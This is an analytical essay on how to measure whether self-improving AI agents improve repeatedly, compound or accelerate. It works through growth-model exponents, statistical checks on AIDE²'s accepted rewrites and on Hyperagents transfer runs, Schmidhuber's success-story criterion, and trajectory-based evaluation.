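Suppose an agent gains 0.10 units of ability per $1,000 when its ability is 1 and 0.15 when its ability is 2. Then b = log 1.5/log 2 ≈ 0.58. If the second rate could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.25, b could be anywhere from 0 to 1.3, a range that runs from steady progress to explosive growth. Researchers therefore need precise measurements of both ability and the rate of improvement, averaged over repeated runs with the same budget.

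Researchers also need a run with the original improver to find out whether the improvement compounds. Suppose the original improver, starting from the agent with ability 2, gains only 0.05 per $1,000. With the improver unchanged, the rate has halved while ability has doubled, so h = 1. The updated improver gains three times as much from the same starting point, so p = log 3/log 2 ≈ 1.58. The difference, p − h, is again 0.58, but the added run shows that a steep rise in difficulty is partly cancelling out strong compounding.

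The hardest part is choosing the scale for ability. If one researcher measures ability as A and another as A², a run with b = 0 on the first scale has b = 0.5 on the second, so the same run is steady on one scale and accelerating on the other. Using a scale with a practical meaning avoids an arbitrary choice. For example, researchers could define an agent's ability as how many times as much money the seed would need to get equally good results.

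Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer would have to see to distinguish exponential growth from something faster. In their model, improvements of equal percentage size arrive at random times, and the question is whether the rate of arrival stays constant or rises with ability. For a 5% risk of error in either direction, the number needed is approximately

n ≈ 3.2 × [(b − 1) × ln(1 + s)]^(−2/3)

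where s is the size of each improvement. With b = 1.39, this gives about 29 improvements if each raises ability by 10%, and about 130 if each raises it by 1%. About eight are enough if each one doubles ability. These figures assume that the observer sees every real improvement and already knows the starting rate and the size of the possible acceleration. Someone studying a real run would probably need more.

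### AIDE²'s seven accepted rewrites

AIDE²'s main run produced 100 agents, counting the seed. It accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the best agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues describe the main run as a sustained trend of improvements. They chose repeated acceptance as a criterion because a single good rewrite could be a fluke.

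The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence for such a trend. AIDE² accepts a rewrite when its grade beats the best so far, which can happen by chance. If all 100 agents had been equally good, the run would still have accepted 4.2 rewrites on average, and seven or more about 11% of the time. If all three runs were equally long, chance alone would have produced an average of 12.6 acceptances across them, and the actual total was 13.

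The comparison somewhat overstates how much chance could explain, because some rewrites crashed and many others were clearly worse than the best agent. The main run's gain of 0.075 is also much larger than the differences of 0.004 to 0.007 that Srikanth and colleagues attribute to noise. So at least some of the rewrites were probably real improvements, but the count doesn't show how many.

Fortunately, they also tested the agent from step 47 on the four held-out benchmarks, which makes it possible to divide the gains into two stages:

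| Benchmark | Gain from seed to step 47 | Gain from step 47 to step 85 |
|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest rating) | 177 ± 42 | 77 ± 28 |
| MLE-Bench (percentile, 0 to 1) | 0.052 ± 0.008 | −0.008 ± 0.012 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.536 ± 0.205 | −0.005 ± 0.006 |
| FML-Bench (improvement, %) | 4.7 ± 1.5 | 0.2 ± 1.6 |

The figures after ± are standard errors, calculated as if the agents' scores were independent.

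On ALE-Bench, both stages brought an improvement of more than two standard errors, which is good evidence of repeated gains. On the other three benchmarks, all the measurable improvement came by step 47. A plot of the best grade so far shows two more successes after that point, but they made no detectable difference outside contest problems.

Later gains probably build on earlier ones. Each rewrite started from the code of the best agent so far, so the final agent descends from the one at step 47, and it does better than that agent on ALE-Bench. But Srikanth and colleagues didn't compare the final agent with 99 independent rewrites of the seed.

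The main run can't show compounding, because its improver never changed, and the ignition test was inconclusive.

Whether the run accelerated depends on the scale used to measure ability. On ALE-Bench, the agent gained 3.8 rating points per step up to step 47 and 2.0 per step after that, which looks like a slowdown, although the difference is only slightly more than one standard error. The final agent's own rating rose by 68 points when it got four times the money and a longer time limit. If 68 points were always worth four times the budget, an assumption made only for illustration, the seed would need about 37 times its budget to match the agent at step 47 and about 180 times to match the final one. Measured in multiples of the seed's budget, ability rose by 36 in the first 47 steps and by about 140 in the next 38, which looks like an acceleration.

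With the same ratings, improvement therefore appears to slow on one scale and accelerate on the other. Even on the budget scale, the percentage growth per step fell by almost half, which is not evidence that b > 1. Nor can b be estimated reliably from these ratings, because they give only three data points from one run and the value of 68 points may be quite different for weaker agents.

### Accumulation across hyperagent runs

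The 200-round runs on mathematics grading in *Hyperagents* also test whether improvements from one run still help in the next. Zhang and colleagues started five of these runs from hyperagents that had developed on other tasks and five from the initial hyperagent.

| Starting point | Median test score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagent from an earlier run | 0.640 | 0.550 to 0.720 |
| Initial hyperagent | 0.610 | 0.510 to 0.680 |

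The difference was not statistically significant, but Zhang and colleagues consider it meaningful because going from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than going from 0.0 to 0.1. This score-ceiling argument is a good reason not to dismiss a small gain near the top of a scale, but it doesn't make the measurement more precise, and the intervals overlap almost entirely. The gain is also modest on an unbounded scale, where the odds of a correct grade rise by about 14%, from 1.56 to 1.78.

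The comparison also gives the transferred hyperagents a head start. They came from earlier runs of 100 rounds, so they had up to 300 rounds in total, compared with 200 for the runs that started afresh. A fair test would give the initial hyperagent the extra 100 rounds on mathematics grading. If improvement compounds strongly, the transferred hyperagents should still do better.

A separate experiment in the same paper suggests that the later rounds added little. Zhang and colleagues kept the transferred improvers fixed, and the agents those improvers produced reached a median score of 0.630 after 50 rounds. In the 200-round runs, where the improver could change, the median was only 0.010 higher. There was still room to improve, since the hand-built grader scored 0.670 on the same test problems.

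Zhang and colleagues conclude that improvements compound across runs, which goes beyond this evidence. They are more cautious about acceleration, writing that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They note that the tasks, the evaluation and the method of choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments. Changing these might help a run escape a plateau, but changing the tasks or the evaluation would also make early and late scores harder to compare.

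### The success-story criterion

Researchers proposed a test for lasting self-improvement long before language-model agents existed. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that occasionally checks its past changes to itself and undoes those that have not led to faster reward.

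Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂, …, t_V be the times of the changes that are still in place. The changes survive if

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < … < (R(t) − R(t_V))/(t − t_V)

Each fraction is the average reward per unit of time since a given point. The average since the first change therefore has to be higher than the lifetime average, and the average since each later change has to be higher than the average since the change before it.

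Suppose an agent changes itself after 40 hours and again after 70. It has earned 8 points by hour 40, 20 by hour 70 and 35 by hour 100. Its average is 0.35 points an hour over its lifetime, 0.45 since the first change and 0.50 since the second. Each average is higher than the one before, so the agent keeps both changes. If it had only 30 points by hour 100, the averages would be 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33. The agent would then keep the first change and undo the second by restoring a saved copy of its earlier settings.

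Time spent on learning and testing counts, so a change that takes more time than it saves will fail. Changes also have to keep passing later checks. AIDE², by contrast, compares a rewrite's grade with the best so far and never measures that grade again. A rewrite that scored well by luck can therefore stay in place and cause better versions to be rejected later.

Schmidhuber and colleagues call a surviving change the start of a "reward acceleration", but this means only that reward comes in faster than before. Suppose reward per round equals ability, and consider the growth model's unchanging improver, for which each gain is harder than the last. After 20 rounds, the average reward per round is 1.70 since the start, 1.99 since round 10 and 2.12 since round 15. Changes made at those points pass the test, although the gains are shrinking and nothing compounds. Any run in which ability keeps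 rising passes, whatever the value of b.

The criterion can test for acceleration if the reward is the gain in ability itself. With b = 0, the average gain is 0.10 per round both since the start and since round 10, so the run fails. With b = 1, the average gain per round after 20 rounds is 0.32 since the start and 0.47 since round 10, so the run passes. Passing still doesn't show whether earlier improvements caused the acceleration, because the engineer with a weekly 10% speed-up would pass too.

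The test has other weaknesses as a measure of cause and effect. A change gets credit for all later reward, so a useless change can survive if a good one follows it or if the tasks get easier. An agent can also satisfy the criterion by never changing. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee steadily rising reward or predict how fast an agent will improve. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) considers the method much weaker in theory than a machine that proves the value of its changes, because the method relies on measured results.

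### Scoring the whole trajectory

Ren and colleagues recommend judging a self-improving agent by its whole trajectory instead of its best score. They ask researchers to report m_t, the expected score of version t on held-out tasks, throughout the run, up to a spending limit fixed in advance. They also ask researchers to state when they will test the agent and when they will stop, repeat the run to measure how much the trajectory varies, and report how often the agent fails tasks it used to solve.

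Scoring the agent from each round on held-out tasks, and recording what the round cost, fixes several problems with the usual plot. The trajectory can fall, as AIDE²'s did slightly on MLE-Bench, and an agent selected for a lucky score has no advantage on the held-out tasks. The spending record also shows whether plotting ability against rounds is misleading. If three rounds add 1, 2 and 4 units of ability but cost $100, $400 and $1,600, the gain per round doubles each time while the gain per dollar halves.

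For a system with an archive, researchers would have to decide which agent counts as version t. A sensible choice is the agent that the run would return if it stopped at that point, because a user would get that agent for the money spent so far.

A trajectory alone can establish repeated gains, and it can establish acceleration if the score has a suitable scale with no upper limit. It can't establish compounding benefits, which Ren and colleagues say evaluations should check for, because an updated improver facing harder problems can produce the same curve as a fixed improver facing easier ones. To tell these cases apart, researchers could save the agent at several points in the run and let both the original and the updated improver continue from each one with the same budget.
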